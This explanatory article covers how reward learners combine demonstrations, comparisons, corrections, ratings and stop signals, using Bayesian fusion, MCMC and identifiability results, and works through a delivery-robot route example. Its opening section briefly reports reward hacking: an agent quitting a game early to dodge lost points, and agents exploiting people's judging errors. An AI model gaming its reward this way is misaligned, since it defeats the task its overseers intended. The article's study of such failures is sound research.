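# Learning one reward function from several kinds of human feedback

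## What kinds of feedback can a reward learner use, and what does combining them mean?

Reward learning is the part of machine learning that tries to work out what a person wants from what the person does. The person might carry out a task while the system records it, choose the better of two attempts, push a robot's arm to one side, give a mark out of ten or hit a stop button. A reward learner uses this evidence to build a reward function, a rule that puts a number on behaviour, and an agent then trains to make that number as high as it can. Researchers first used the approach on robots and simulated agents. It is now a standard step in training language models, where it is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF has mostly used one type of evidence, a person's choice between two answers, which Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) call "a very limited way to provide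 feedback" in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*. A smaller line of research builds learners that use several feedback types at once.

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. An agent is in some state (for a robot, its position and its sensor readings), takes an action, and ends up in a new state. A sequence of states and actions is a trajectory, written ξ. The reward function R(s, a) puts a number on taking action a in state s. The return of a trajectory is the sum of the rewards along it, with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks the later ones:

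R(ξ) = R(s₀, a₀) + γ·R(s₁, a₁) + γ²·R(s₂, a₂) + …

A language model fits the same framework. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, each action adds a word or a piece of one, and the trajectory is the full response. Much of the literature leaves out the individual steps and uses "the reward of a trajectory", r(ξ), to mean its return.

A designer usually writes the reward function by hand. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes how this goes wrong. Success is hard to define for many tasks, and a reward that arrives only at the end gives the agent little to learn from, so designers add rewards for things that usually go along with success. The agent then collects those rewards without doing the task. In one of the survey's examples, an agent quit a game early to avoid losing points.

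*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) gives a milder example that is probably closer to the problems engineers face daily. Its robot arm has a reward with three terms, for efficient motion, distance from a person and distance from a table. Raising the weight on efficiency to smooth the motion in one room may make the arm pass too close to the person in another. Learning the weights from people avoids this hand-tuning, but an agent can learn to exploit the errors people make when they judge it. Kaufmann and colleagues report an ongoing debate about how much RLHF helps.

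### A robot with three routes

As a running example, suppose a delivery robot can take one of three routes through a building. Each route has a score for speed and a score for clearance from people: (1, 0) for the fast route, (0.7, 0.7) for the middle route and (0, 1) for the wide route. A route's reward is a weighted sum of its two scores, and the robot has narrowed the weights down to three candidates: "speed" (1, 0), "balanced" (0.5, 0.5) and "clearance" (0, 1).

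| Route | Scores (speed, clearance) | Reward under "speed" | Reward under "balanced" | Reward under "clearance" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Middle | (0.7, 0.7) | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Wide | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

Each candidate reward function has a different best route, so the robot has to find out which candidate the people in the building hold. The middle route earns 0.7 under all three, so the candidates differ only in how they value the other routes.

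### The five feedback types

In a demonstration, the person does the task, for example by steering the robot down the middle route or writing the answer that a language model ought to have given. A demonstration carries a lot of evidence because it implies that the person's choice was better than everything else they could have done. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave a learner in a small grid world five pieces of feedback of a single type. They then measured the size of the feasible reward set, meaning all the reward functions that still fit the feedback. Demonstrations left the smallest set and stop signals the largest.

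Demonstrations take time, and the person giving them has to be able to do the task well. Kaufmann and colleagues add that learners struggle to outperform their demonstrator, and that people often don't demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine. Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) point out in *MAVRL* that demonstrations constrain the reward only along the path the expert took.

In a comparison, a person looks at two trajectories and picks the better one, which doesn't require knowing how to control the robot. But each choice carries at most one bit of information, and Kaufmann and colleagues cite work in which reward models trained on comparisons assigned credit to the wrong feature. Researchers have extended the format by adding options for "equally good" and "cannot compare", or by showing more than two responses at once. Showing more responses helps in language tasks because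 a labeller who has already read the background can judge an extra one with little effort. Comparisons also require trajectories that are similar enough to compare, and two that began in different situations may not be.

Comparisons overtake the other types of feedback when there is enough data. Larian and colleagues prove that with unlimited data, comparisons leave a smaller feasible set of reward functions than demonstrations, corrections or stops. This is because a teacher can compare any two trajectories, while a demonstration only gives information about the alternatives that start from the same place. The proof assumes unlimited, error-free answers, so the five-query ranking is the better guide to a real project.

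In a correction, the person changes something the agent did, for example by pushing the arm, taking over the controls or rewriting a paragraph. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) formally defines a correction as a change to a segment of behaviour that makes the segment better. Correcting is harder than choosing between two recordings because the person has to spot the fault and think of an improvement, but they don't have to demonstrate the whole task, and their effort goes to the parts the agent got wrong. If the person fixes a trajectory afterwards, the learner can compare the two versions, but if they step in halfway, it can only estimate how the original would have ended. In robotics, the evidence has usually been how the person moved the robot. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) adds a second option, in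 which the person rearranges the scene instead.

A rating scores a single trajectory, for example with a thumbs up or a number from 1 to 10. Sources disagree about how much effort rating takes. Kaufmann and colleagues argue that people rating a trajectory in isolation have no reference point and must keep the scale consistent themselves, and that pairwise comparisons are generally easier. Participants who rated robot tasks for *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) reported low cognitive workload, though their ratings varied a great deal from person to person. Both can be true, because ratings can be easy to give but hard to give consistently.

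A reward learner also needs a way to interpret numerical ratings. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues train the reward model to predict the number itself. Baur and colleagues use only the order, so an 8 beats a 6 by an unknown margin. Using only the order is safer if people use the scale unevenly, but it discards information about how strongly they prefer one option to another.

A stop signal takes the least effort to give and is often a by-product of someone supervising a robot for safety. It also provides the least information, because it shows that the person found the behaviour unacceptable but not what would have been better. Kaufmann and colleagues class stops as a supplement that cannot support a reward model alone. However, in a second grid world, which contained lava, Larian and colleagues found that stops did better than comparisons when feedback was drawn at random. The stops clustered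 just before the robot would have entered the lava, which was the largest term in the true reward, while two randomly chosen trajectories seldom differed in whether they touched it.

People give other kinds of feedback, including spoken instructions, marks on the features that matter, and draft reward functions. Most work on combining feedback uses the five kinds above.

### Feedback as a choice

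To learn from both a push on a robot's arm and a rating out of ten, a learner needs a common way to interpret them. Jeon and colleagues supplied one that much of the later work builds on. They treat every piece of feedback as a choice the person made from a set of options, and they call the choice reward-rational if the person picks options more often when they rank higher under the reward the learner is trying to find.

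The method needs a choice set C and a grounding function ψ. The choice set contains the options the person could have taken. These may be explicit, as when the person compares two videos, or unlisted, as in a demonstration. The grounding function turns each option into a trajectory, which the learner needs because a reward function can score a trajectory but not a button press.

| Feedback type | Options the person chose from | Trajectory each option stands for |
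|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have shown | That trajectory |
| Comparison | The two trajectories on display | That trajectory |
| Correction | Every push the person could have given | The robot's own trajectory, bent smoothly to pass through the new point |
| Stop signal | Press the button, or do nothing | For a press, the trajectory so far and then standing still; for nothing, the trajectory the robot was going to complete |
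| Rating (thumbs up or down) | Reward, or punish | For a reward, the trajectory the robot took; for a punishment, the one the person had expected |

The last row is based on studies, cited by Jeon and colleagues, in which people rewarded and punished an agent according to how its performance compared with their expectations. A thumbs down for a decent performance may therefore only mean that the person expected more.

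With both ingredients in place, one formula gives the probability that the person picks option c if r is the true reward:

P(c | r, C) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′))), with the sum over every option c′ in C

The response model, also called the likelihood, has a rationality coefficient β that sets how reliably the person picks the higher-reward option. When β is 0 the choice is random, and as β approaches infinity the chance of error approaches zero.

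Suppose now that someone steers the delivery robot along the middle route, and take β = 5. This is a demonstration, so the choice set holds all three routes. Under "balanced" the middle route has reward 0.7 and the others 0.5. The exponentials are 33.1 for the middle route and 12.2 for each of the others, so the probability of choosing the middle route is 33.1 / 57.5, or 58%. Under "speed" the fast route has reward 1 and an exponential of 148.4, so the probability of choosing the middle route falls to 18%. It is also 18% under "clearance", where the wide route is the most likely choice. The demonstration therefore favours "balanced" over the other two.

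A comparison uses the same formula with a shorter list of options. Suppose the person is shown the fast and middle routes and picks the middle one. That answer has a probability of 18% under "speed", 73% under "balanced" and 97% under "clearance". It counts heavily against "speed" and, if anything, slightly favours "clearance" over "balanced", because someone who cares only about clearance would have found the question easier. Bayes' rule uses probabilities like these to compute a posterior, the learner's updated probabilities over the candidate rewards. If the person never makes mistakes (β at infinity), each choice becomes a hard constraint. The demonstration then leaves only "balanced" possible, while the comparison leaves both "balanced" and "clearance".

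The same route, chosen by the same person, supports different conclusions depending on which other routes were available. When learning from a demonstration, the learner has to guess what those were, and Jeon and colleagues flag this as the risk of implicit choice sets. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) classifies the ways in which the learner's assumed set can differ from the person's real one. In the route example, suppose the door to the wide corridor was locked. The person could choose only between the fast and middle routes, and someone who cares only about clearance would take the middle route 97% of the time. A learner that still assumes all three routes were available would calculate that probability as 18%, and would wrongly lower its estimate of how likely it is that the person cares only about clearance.

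Corrections are ambiguous in the same way. The table follows Jeon and colleagues, who treat a correction as a choice among all the pushes the person could have given. Larian and colleagues instead treat it as a choice between the robot's trajectory and the improved one. If someone nudges the robot from the fast route to the middle one, the first reading gives the same numbers as the demonstration, and the second gives the same numbers as the comparison. The right reading depends on whether the person could as easily have pushed the robot all the way to the wide route.

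Jeon and colleagues derive the exponential formula from the economist Herbert Simon's idea that people settle for good enough. They assume only that the person's choices fall short of the best option by some average amount ε. Many probability distributions fit that assumption, including ones based on other curves that rise with reward. The exponential formula is the one with the most entropy, meaning that it adds no further assumptions. Each ε corresponds to exactly one β, and a larger ε gives a smaller β.

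It's a decent argument for a default, but real mistakes have patterns that an average shortfall doesn't capture. Someone also has to set β, and *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports better inference when the learner fits it to data. The value matters in the toy problem, where at β = 1 the demonstration of the middle route has probability 35%, 38% and 35% under the three candidates, so the robot learns almost nothing from it.

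Some feedback fits the formula badly. A score from 1 to 10 isn't naturally a choice among trajectories, so Baur and colleagues model ratings separately. They assume that the person forms a noisy impression of the trajectory's return and sorts it into bins, with cut-off points that needn't be evenly spaced. The probability of rating k is F(tₖ − R(ξ)) − F(tₖ₋₁ − R(ξ)), where the t's are the cut-offs and F is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. For stops, they replace the choice between pressing and not pressing with a model of when the person presses. At each step the probability of a stop is 1 − exp(−λD), where D is the total return the agent has lost so far, with older mistakes counting for less, and λ sets how unforgiving the person is. Under this model, every earlier moment at which the person let the agent continue also counts as evidence.

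To combine several types of feedback, a learner needs a response model for each type, with the same unknown reward in all of them, so the single formula isn't strictly necessary.

### Three ways to combine

The most direct way to combine types of feedback is to use them all to update one shared posterior over rewards or, with a neural network, to minimize one shared loss. If each piece of feedback depends only on the reward and on the person's own noise, the probability of seeing all of it is the product of the separate probabilities, and each type can keep its own choice set, grounding and β. The order in which the feedback arrived doesn't affect the product.

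Jeon and colleagues give an example with the robot arm, starting from 1,371 possible weightings of its three reward terms. A designer first writes a draft reward that works in two training environments, and the learner treats the draft only as evidence about the true reward. Many weightings remain, and some of them produce bad motions in two test environments. The person then improves one of the robot's trajectories, which rules out the weightings that sacrifice too much efficiency to stay near the table, and finally answers one comparison. All the weightings that remain produce the right motion in all four environments. The researchers derived this feedback without errors from a true reward they had fixed beforehand, so the example illustrates how kinds of feedback can be combined but is not evidence about real users.

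The product also leaves out the information in a person's choice of feedback type. For example, a person who stops a robot has chosen not to correct it, and that choice is a clue about how bad the situation looked. Jeon and colleagues call this meta-choice and propose modeling it as another reward-rational choice, made over feedback types.

Combining feedback types in one loss doesn't guarantee a principled weighting between them. Baur and colleagues criticize an earlier robot learner by Mehta and Losey on this point. It learned from demonstrations, corrections and comparisons by adding up one loss term per type, and design choices such as how often to sample each type determined how much each one counted. In Baur and colleagues' method, the response models are meant to set the weighting.

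The second way is to use the types one after another. Typically the learner fits a reward model to demonstrations and then refines it with comparisons, as Ibarz and colleagues did for Atari games in 2018. The demonstrations supply a starting point, but later training can drift away from them unless the designer keeps them in the second stage's loss. In the robot-arm case, feedback also came in stages, but the early evidence constrained the answer throughout.

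The learner can also train a separate reward model for each type of feedback and merge the models at the end. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues did this with six feedback types, combining the six models in an ensemble. This lets a team use the training method that suits each type and add a new type without changing the other models. But the models may not share a scale. Adding 100 to the reward of every route in the example doesn't change the probabilities from the comparison formula, so a model trained on comparisons has no fixed zero, whereas a model trained to predict marks from 1 to 10 does. If the raw outputs were averaged, whichever model had the larger spread of outputs would determine the robot's route, so the outputs have to be rescaled first. Baur and colleagues object that existing methods do this by rule of thumb.

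## How does Bayesian fusion turn different kinds of feedback into one belief?

A learner that updates one shared posterior does not need to rescale the different kinds of feedback. Each response enters the calculation as a probability, and a probability of 0.4 means the same thing whether it describes a push on a robot's arm or a mark out of ten.

Write R for a candidate reward function, D₁ for a person's demonstrations and D₂ for their comparisons. Bayes' rule gives

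P(R | D₁, D₂) = P(D₁, D₂ | R) · P(R) / P(D₁, D₂)

P(R) is the prior, the probability that the learner gave R before it saw any feedback. The denominator is the same for every candidate and only makes the posterior add up to 1. That leaves P(D₁, D₂ | R), the probability of all the feedback together, which the rules of probability always let us split in two:

P(D₁, D₂ | R) = P(D₁ | R) · P(D₂ | R, D₁)

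The last factor is awkward. It asks how likely the person's comparisons are given the reward and also given the way they demonstrated, and a learner with five feedback types would need a model like that for every combination. So fusion methods assume that responses are independent once the reward is fixed. D₁ then drops out of the last factor, the same step works for every other type, and the posterior becomes a product:

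P(R | D) ∝ P(R) · P(demonstrations | R) · P(comparisons | R) · P(ratings | R) · P(corrections | R) · P(stops | R)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Within each type, the likelihood is again a product over the individual responses.

Under this assumption, a person's responses are related only through the reward. Someone who demonstrates the wide route will probably also prefer it in a comparison, and the learner relies on that. A misunderstanding, a bad mood or a wish to be consistent with an earlier answer would also connect the responses, but the product of likelihoods doesn't account for such connections.

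### A likelihood for each type

In the table below, R(ξ) is the return of trajectory ξ under the candidate reward, and β can differ between rows. The last column matters later, when the learner has to repeat the calculation for many candidates.

| Feedback | Likelihood under a candidate reward | What the learner computes per candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Product over the steps of exp(β·Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β·Q(s, b)), summing over every action b | The value of every action at each visited state |
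| Comparison, A over B | exp(β·R(A)) / [exp(β·R(A)) + exp(β·R(B))] | Two returns |
| Rating of k | F(tₖ − β·R(ξ)) − F(tₖ₋₁ − β·R(ξ)) | One return |
| Correction of ξ into ξ′ | exp(β·R(ξ′)) / [exp(β·R(ξ′)) + exp(β·R(ξ))] | Two returns |
| Stop after step τ | exp(β·R(ξ up to τ)) / Σ exp(β·R(ξ up to k)), summing over every possible stopping point k | The running return at each step |

For a demonstration, Q(s, a) is the action value, the return a person can expect if they take action a in state s and act well afterwards. The earlier formula treated a demonstration as a choice among whole trajectories. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* points out that this fails when the world is partly random, since a person can choose an action but not what happens next. The delivery robot example has only one decision, so the value of choosing a route is the route's reward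 and the two formulas agree.

The comparison formula is the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952. The rating formula is an ordered logit, the cut-off model that Baur and colleagues use, with an added β that lets the learner treat some people's ratings as noisier than others'.

The table uses the comparison reading for corrections, but researchers have tried others. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) describes work that treats a local correction as a fragment of a demonstration and extrapolates the rest. Another variant subtracts a penalty for the size of the push, since someone who gives a small nudge may want a large change but not want to push harder.

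The stop formula assumes that the person can see the robot's whole plan and picks the best moment to end it. Suppose the plan has three steps. Two candidate reward functions both give the first two steps a reward of 1 each, but one gives the third step 1 and the other gives it −5. With β = 2, the person has an 87% chance of stopping the robot after step two if the third step is harmful and a 12% chance if it isn't, so a stop there favours the "harmful" candidate by about seven to one. Under Baur and colleagues' model, where the chance of a stop depends on the mistakes so far, the same stop would be evidence against the steps the robot had already taken. A designer therefore has to know whether supervisors are looking at a planned path on a screen or reacting to what the robot has just done.

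### Working through the route example

Suppose the delivery robot starts with equal priors on "speed", "balanced" and "clearance", and uses β = 2. A person steers it along the middle route. Later, the same person is asked to compare the wide and fast routes and picks the wide one.

For the demonstration, the exponentials are e² = 7.39 for a reward of 1, e^1.4 = 4.06 for 0.7, e¹ = 2.72 for 0.5 and e⁰ = 1 for 0. Under "speed", the exponentials for the fast, middle and wide routes are 7.39, 4.06 and 1, so the probability of the middle route is 4.06 / 12.44 = 0.326. Under "clearance", the fast and wide routes swap values, so the probability is again 0.326. Under "balanced", it is 4.06 / (2.72 + 4.06 + 2.72) = 0.427.

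For the comparison, the probability of preferring wide to fast is 1 / (1 + 7.39) = 0.119 under "speed", 0.5 under "balanced" and 7.39 / 8.39 = 0.881 under "clearance".

| | Speed | Balanced | Clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Probability of demonstrating the middle route | 0.326 | 0.427 | 0.326 |
| Posterior after the demonstration | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Probability of preferring wide to fast | 0.119 | 0.500 | 0.881 |
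| Product of the two probabilities | 0.039 | 0.214 | 0.287 |
| Posterior after both | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.53 |

Dividing each value by the total for its row gives the posterior. After the demonstration, the total is 0.326 + 0.427 + 0.326 = 1.079, and 0.427 / 1.079 = 0.40. After both responses, the products add up to 0.540, and 0.287 / 0.540 = 0.53.

The demonstration slightly favoured "balanced", by a factor of 0.427 / 0.326 = 1.31, but did not distinguish "speed" from "clearance". The comparison provided nearly all the evidence between those two, favouring "clearance" by 7.4 to 1. It left the probability of "balanced" at exactly 0.40. A candidate's probability rises only if the candidate gave the observed answer a higher probability than the learner's beliefs did on average. That average was 0.5, the same probability that "balanced" gave.

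The robot can then choose the route with the highest expected reward. After the demonstration, that was the middle route, at 0.70 against 0.50 for each of the others. After the comparison, it is the wide route, by 0.73 to 0.70. One comparison was enough to move the robot off the demonstrated route because the demonstration was weak evidence. At β = 2, the learner's model gives someone who holds the "balanced" reward only a 43% chance of demonstrating the middle route.

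### When two answers share one mistake

Now suppose the person really holds the "speed" reward but is wrong about the fast corridor. They think it is still full of building work, slow and crowded, and would score it (0, 0). They demonstrate the middle route, which is sensible given what they believe. Then they watch three recordings of the robot in the fast corridor and give each a thumbs down.

In a rating model with a single cut-off at 1, a thumbs down has probability F(1 − 2R). For the fast route this is 0.27 under "speed", 0.50 under "balanced" and 0.73 under "clearance". A learner that multiplies all the evidence together cubes these numbers for the three ratings, multiplies by the demonstration's probabilities and normalizes. The results are 0.03, 0.29 and 0.68, which nearly rules out "speed", the true reward. The same misunderstanding caused all three ratings and had already influenced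 the demonstration, but the learner counted it each time as new evidence.

Overcounting would do less harm if it affected all the feedback equally. With a flat prior, counting every response twice sharpens the posterior but leaves the same reward function most probable. The learner would be overconfident and might stop asking questions too early. Uneven overcounting can change which reward function is most probable, because many ratings that share one error can outweigh a careful demonstration. Learners that combine feedback types risk this because some types are much quicker to collect than others.

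An easy fix is to discount. If k responses have errors with correlation ρ, and the errors follow a normal distribution, they are worth

k / [1 + (k − 1)·ρ]

independent responses. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, use this formula as a starting point for a study of how language models combine reports that share a source. In their simulated world each report is right 65% of the time. Three agreeing reports from one source are worth 3 independent ones when their errors are unrelated, 1.70 at a correlation of 0.3, 1.27 at 0.6 and 1 when they are copies. The normal formula would give 1.88 and 1.36 for the two middle cases, so it is a fair guide that is slightly too generous.

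Errors in feedback can be correlated strongly enough to matter in practice. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured ten language models acting as judges on a benchmark of paired answers and found a mean error correlation of 0.21, which makes the ten worth about 3.5 independent judges. When one judge was wrong, another was wrong half the time. But these judges all gave the same kind of verdict. A learner that combines feedback types needs a different correlation, between a person's errors in demonstrating and their errors in rating.

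A blunter discount counts each source only once. This is exactly right when a source's reports are copies of one another, but it discards information when they are not. When the reports in Shao and colleagues' world were independent, keeping only the first from each source gave the final probability a root-mean-square error of about 0.21. Using the majority view of each source's three reports reduced the error to about 0.14.

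Discounting also can't tell which way the shared error points. In the route example, treating the three ratings as worth 1.5 moves "speed" only from 0.03 to 0.11. To do better, the learner needs a model of the misunderstanding itself. Let m stand for whether the person has the wrong idea about the corridor. The responses are independent again once both R and m are fixed, so the learner can multiply them for each value of m and then average:

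P(D | R) = Σ P(m) · P(demonstration | R, m) · P(ratings | R, m), summing over the values of m

If the learner gives the misunderstanding a 20% chance, the posterior changes considerably.

| How the learner treats the four responses | Speed | Balanced | Clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.68 |
| Three ratings discounted to 1.5 (ρ = 0.5) | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| 20% chance of the misunderstanding | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.47 |

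"Clearance" still leads, and four responses from a misinformed person probably can't improve the belief much more than this. But "speed" is now plausible, and another question could confirm it.

The best evidence for modeling the connection between pieces of feedback comes from robot corrections. In *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections*, Li, Canberk and colleagues (2021) had nine people correct two robot arms that were carrying a full grocery bag to the wrong container. Participants could push only one arm at a time, so the first push towards the right container squeezed or stretched the bag, and the next push corrected this. A learner that treats the pushes as independent takes the first one as a sign that the person doesn't care about the bag. It identified the right reward out of three candidates 31% of the time, about the same as guessing. A learner that looked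 only at the final trajectory did so 53% of the time.

Li and colleagues' own learner reached 82%, although results varied a lot between participants. It uses a single likelihood for the whole sequence, which adds up the rewards of the trajectories after each push, gives older trajectories less weight, and subtracts the total effort. Hoegerman and Losey (2023), in *Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions*, also found in a ten-person study that estimates were closer to the reward people were trying to teach when the learner allowed each correction to build on the last.

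In the grocery task, the independence assumption reversed the meaning of the first push. This was worse than exaggerating the evidence, because no discount could have corrected it.

The objection to this approach is that the designer has to guess how each kind of feedback is connected to the reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that an arbitrarily small error in the model of the person can, in the worst case, produce a large error in the inferred reward. In its experiments, however, the reward error fell steadily as the assumed model came closer to how people behaved.

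Jeon and colleagues modeled a person's choice between stopping a robot and correcting it. In their grid world with lava, a learner that took this choice into account had lower regret than one that ignored it, provided that the simulated person chose sensibly. When the person picked a feedback type at random and the learner assumed otherwise, regret was high, so they advise against modeling the choice for people who choose badly. They also note that treating feedback types as independent is reasonable when the robot decides which type to ask for, because the person then considers only one type at a time. This is a reason to control how feedback is collected, but doing so doesn't correct a misunderstanding that the person brings to every question.

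### Computing the posterior

With three candidate rewards, the calculation fits in a small table, and the same method works for a few thousand. The learner lays a grid over the possible reward weights, multiplies the prior by the likelihoods at each point, and divides each product by the sum of all the products. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* does this with 1,000 grid points. The grid is the only approximation, so any other error comes from the response model or from too little feedback.

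A grid becomes impractical when the reward has more than a few weights. With ten values per weight, three weights give 1,000 candidates and ten weights give 10 billion.

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) approximates the posterior without listing every candidate. In its simplest form, the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, the learner starts at some reward function and proposes a small random change. It then computes the ratio of the new candidate's prior times likelihood to the old one's. If the ratio is above 1, it moves; otherwise it moves with a probability equal to the ratio. After many steps, the share of time it has spent near each reward function approximates the posterior. In the route example, if the learner is at "balanced" and proposes "clearance", the ratio is 0.287 / 0.214 = 1.34, so it always moves. In the other direction, it moves about 75% of the time. In the long run, it visits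 "clearance" and "balanced" in the proportion 0.53 to 0.40, which matches their posterior probabilities.

The total over all candidates, P(D), cancels out of the ratio, so the learner never needs it. The denominator inside each likelihood doesn't cancel, because it depends on the reward. For a demonstration, that denominator sums over everything the person could have done, and for a robot arm moving through continuous space it is an integral over all possible motions. Hoegerman and Losey call the problem "doubly intractable" because one normalizer runs over rewards and the other over trajectories.

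Leaving out the inner denominator is usually wrong. The middle route earns 0.7 under all three candidates, so without denominators its demonstration would score the same under each, and the learner's belief would stay at a third each. Hoegerman and Losey prove that, for rewards that are weighted sums of features, the denominator can be safely omitted only if the possible trajectories' feature scores all lie on a sphere centred on zero, which is seldom true in real tasks. Other robot learners replace the denominator with an average over randomly sampled trajectories or with the single largest term. In the route example, the largest-term version gives 0.26, 0.48 and 0.26 after the demonstration, compared with the exact 0.30, 0.40 and 0.30. It becomes more accurate as β grows, because the best trajectory then dominates the sum. Sampling tends to be more accurate for noisier people.

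Hoegerman and Losey's own method, Double Metropolis-Hastings, uses a technique from statistics to make the troublesome denominators cancel. For each proposed reward, the learner runs a second, inner chain to generate an imaginary trajectory that a person with that reward might have produced, then includes this trajectory in the acceptance ratio. On a toy problem, this took 20% longer than the approximations for the same number of steps. The method had the lowest error across three simulated tasks, and the lowest error and regret in the ten-person study. But the rewards in these tests had only two to four features, and it needs a model of the environment good enough to simulate trajectories.

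The amount of computation in each step depends heavily on the feedback type. For a comparison, the learner only adds up the rewards along two trajectories, which takes very little. For a demonstration, it needs action values, so it has to work out how to act well under the proposed reward. This means solving a reinforcement learning problem for each proposal, possibly thousands of times. Baur and colleagues' stop model also uses action values.

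In *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024) measured how this affects PolicyWalk, the original MCMC method for learning rewards from demonstrations. Neighbouring steps of a chain resemble each other, so they counted the seconds needed per effectively independent sample.

| Grid-world states | PolicyWalk | ValueWalk |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.86 s | 0.20 s |
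| 36 | 9.00 s | 0.71 s |
| 144 | 246.43 s | 0.77 s |

PolicyWalk became almost 290 times slower when the number of states grew sixteenfold. ValueWalk, its replacement, reverses the calculation by proposing a set of action values and deriving the rewards that would produce them. An action's reward is its value minus the discounted value of the state it leads to, so this takes simple arithmetic and no planning. On the smallest grid, the two methods gave matching posteriors.

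Even so, ValueWalk needed between 2 and 19 hours on one graphics processor for three small control tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart. AVRIL, a variational method that fits a simple distribution to the posterior with neural networks, took between 1 and 5 minutes. But ValueWalk came close to the expert's performance with fewer demonstrations than AVRIL, and on the grid world AVRIL's posterior was so narrow that it gave the true rewards of the goal and the obstacle extremely low probability. Bajgar and colleagues suggest using the slow method to check the fast ones, which makes sense on small problems. For reward functions with many thousands of weights, learners have so far had to rely on the faster approximations.

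## What does each feedback type leave undetermined, and does combining types settle it?

Even an exact posterior may never concentrate on one reward function. If two candidates give every possible response the same probability, Bayes' rule multiplies the probabilities of both candidates by the same factor at each update, so the ratio between them stays at its prior value however much feedback the person gives. The reward is then only partially identifiable, and the feasible reward set never shrinks to a single member.

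The simplest reward that demonstrations cannot rule out is one that is the same for every action, since it makes any demonstration optimal. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) treats such rewards as the main source of ambiguity in learning from demonstrations, and proposes extra constraints, such as how much better one performer is than another, to narrow the set of possible rewards.

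Ambiguity about the reward is harmless if every reward function that fits the feedback leads to the same behaviour. So how the reward will be used matters, as well as how many candidates remain.

### Scale, constants and shaping

No number of comparisons can separate β from the scale of the reward, because the response model uses only β multiplied by the reward. Suppose the delivery robot's weights can be any two positive numbers, and the person's true weights are 0.4 on speed and 0.6 on clearance. The fast route is then worth 0.4, the middle route 0.7 and the wide route 0.6. With β = 5, the person picks wide over fast 73% of the time and middle over fast 82% of the time. Weights of 2 and 3 with β = 1 give the same percentages, because the gaps between routes are five times larger and β is five times smaller.

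The usual fix is to choose the units. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), a paper on model personalization, requires the weights to sum to 1. The learner can then recover both the weights and the noise level if the options it compares differ in enough ways. This constraint is a convention, so a β of 5 means little unless the reader knows which convention was used.

A second type of choice doesn't supply the missing scale either. Suppose that, with β set to 1, the demonstrations fit weights of 2 and 3 and the comparisons fit weights of 1 and 1.5. The learner can conclude that the person is twice as reliable when demonstrating, but β could be 5 for demonstrations and 2.5 for comparisons, or 10 and 5. A learner that estimates β from data can find only the ratio between the two values until someone fixes the units of reward.

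*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves a more negative result for comparisons. If people can pay more attention to some pairs than to others, and lean towards a default option when they aren't paying attention, then any reward function can reproduce the observed percentages. The 73% for wide over fast may mean that the person values the wide route more, or that they have no preference and tend to pick the option on the left. A prior, a larger model or more answers of the same kind can't resolve this. Swapping the positions of the two options would expose a habit of picking the left one, but the learner has to collect the swapped answers.

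Comparisons also have no fixed zero, as the earlier example of adding 100 to every route showed. *ResponseRank* (2025) points out that scores are meaningful only between items that similar comparisons connect. This affects language models because annotators usually compare two answers to the same prompt. If a reward model gives 5 to an answer about tax law and 3 to a poem, people wouldn't necessarily prefer the first. The comparisons don't fix the offset between the two prompts' scores, so it depends on what the model carries over from one prompt to the other.

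Adding a constant is harmless only if it is added to each trajectory's total reward. Adding 1 to the reward of every step favours longer trajectories, so an agent trained on that reward may take more steps than it needs.

Reward shaping is harder to spot. It changes the reward of individual steps in a way that cancels out over a trajectory:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s′ is the state the step leads to, and Φ, the potential, is any function that gives each state a number, with zero for states where the task ends. Suppose the robot's middle route goes from the lobby through a junction to an office. Give the junction a potential of 10 and the other states 0, with γ = 0.9. Entering the junction adds 0.9 × 10 = 9 to the reward. Leaving it subtracts 10, which the discount reduces to 9. The route's return is therefore unchanged, as is the return of every route that avoids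 the junction.

The learned reward could therefore be high for reaching the junction and low for leaving it, even if people cared about neither, and watching or comparing complete trips wouldn't reveal the error. If the lobby also had a potential of 5, the total reward for every trip starting there would drop by 5, and the best trip would stay the same.

### What unlimited data can and can't reveal

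Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which changes to the reward leave each kind of data unchanged. They assumed unlimited data and a correct response model, including the right β, so any remaining ambiguity comes from the feedback type itself.

| Unlimited feedback | Changes to the reward that stay hidden | Enough to find the best behaviour in the same environment? |
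|---|---|---|
| Error-free demonstrations | Any change that keeps the same actions best | Yes |
| Noisy demonstrations | Shaping | Yes |
| Exact return of each full trajectory | Shaping with a potential of 0 at every start state | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of full trajectories | Shaping with the same potential at every start state | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of any fragments | None | Yes |
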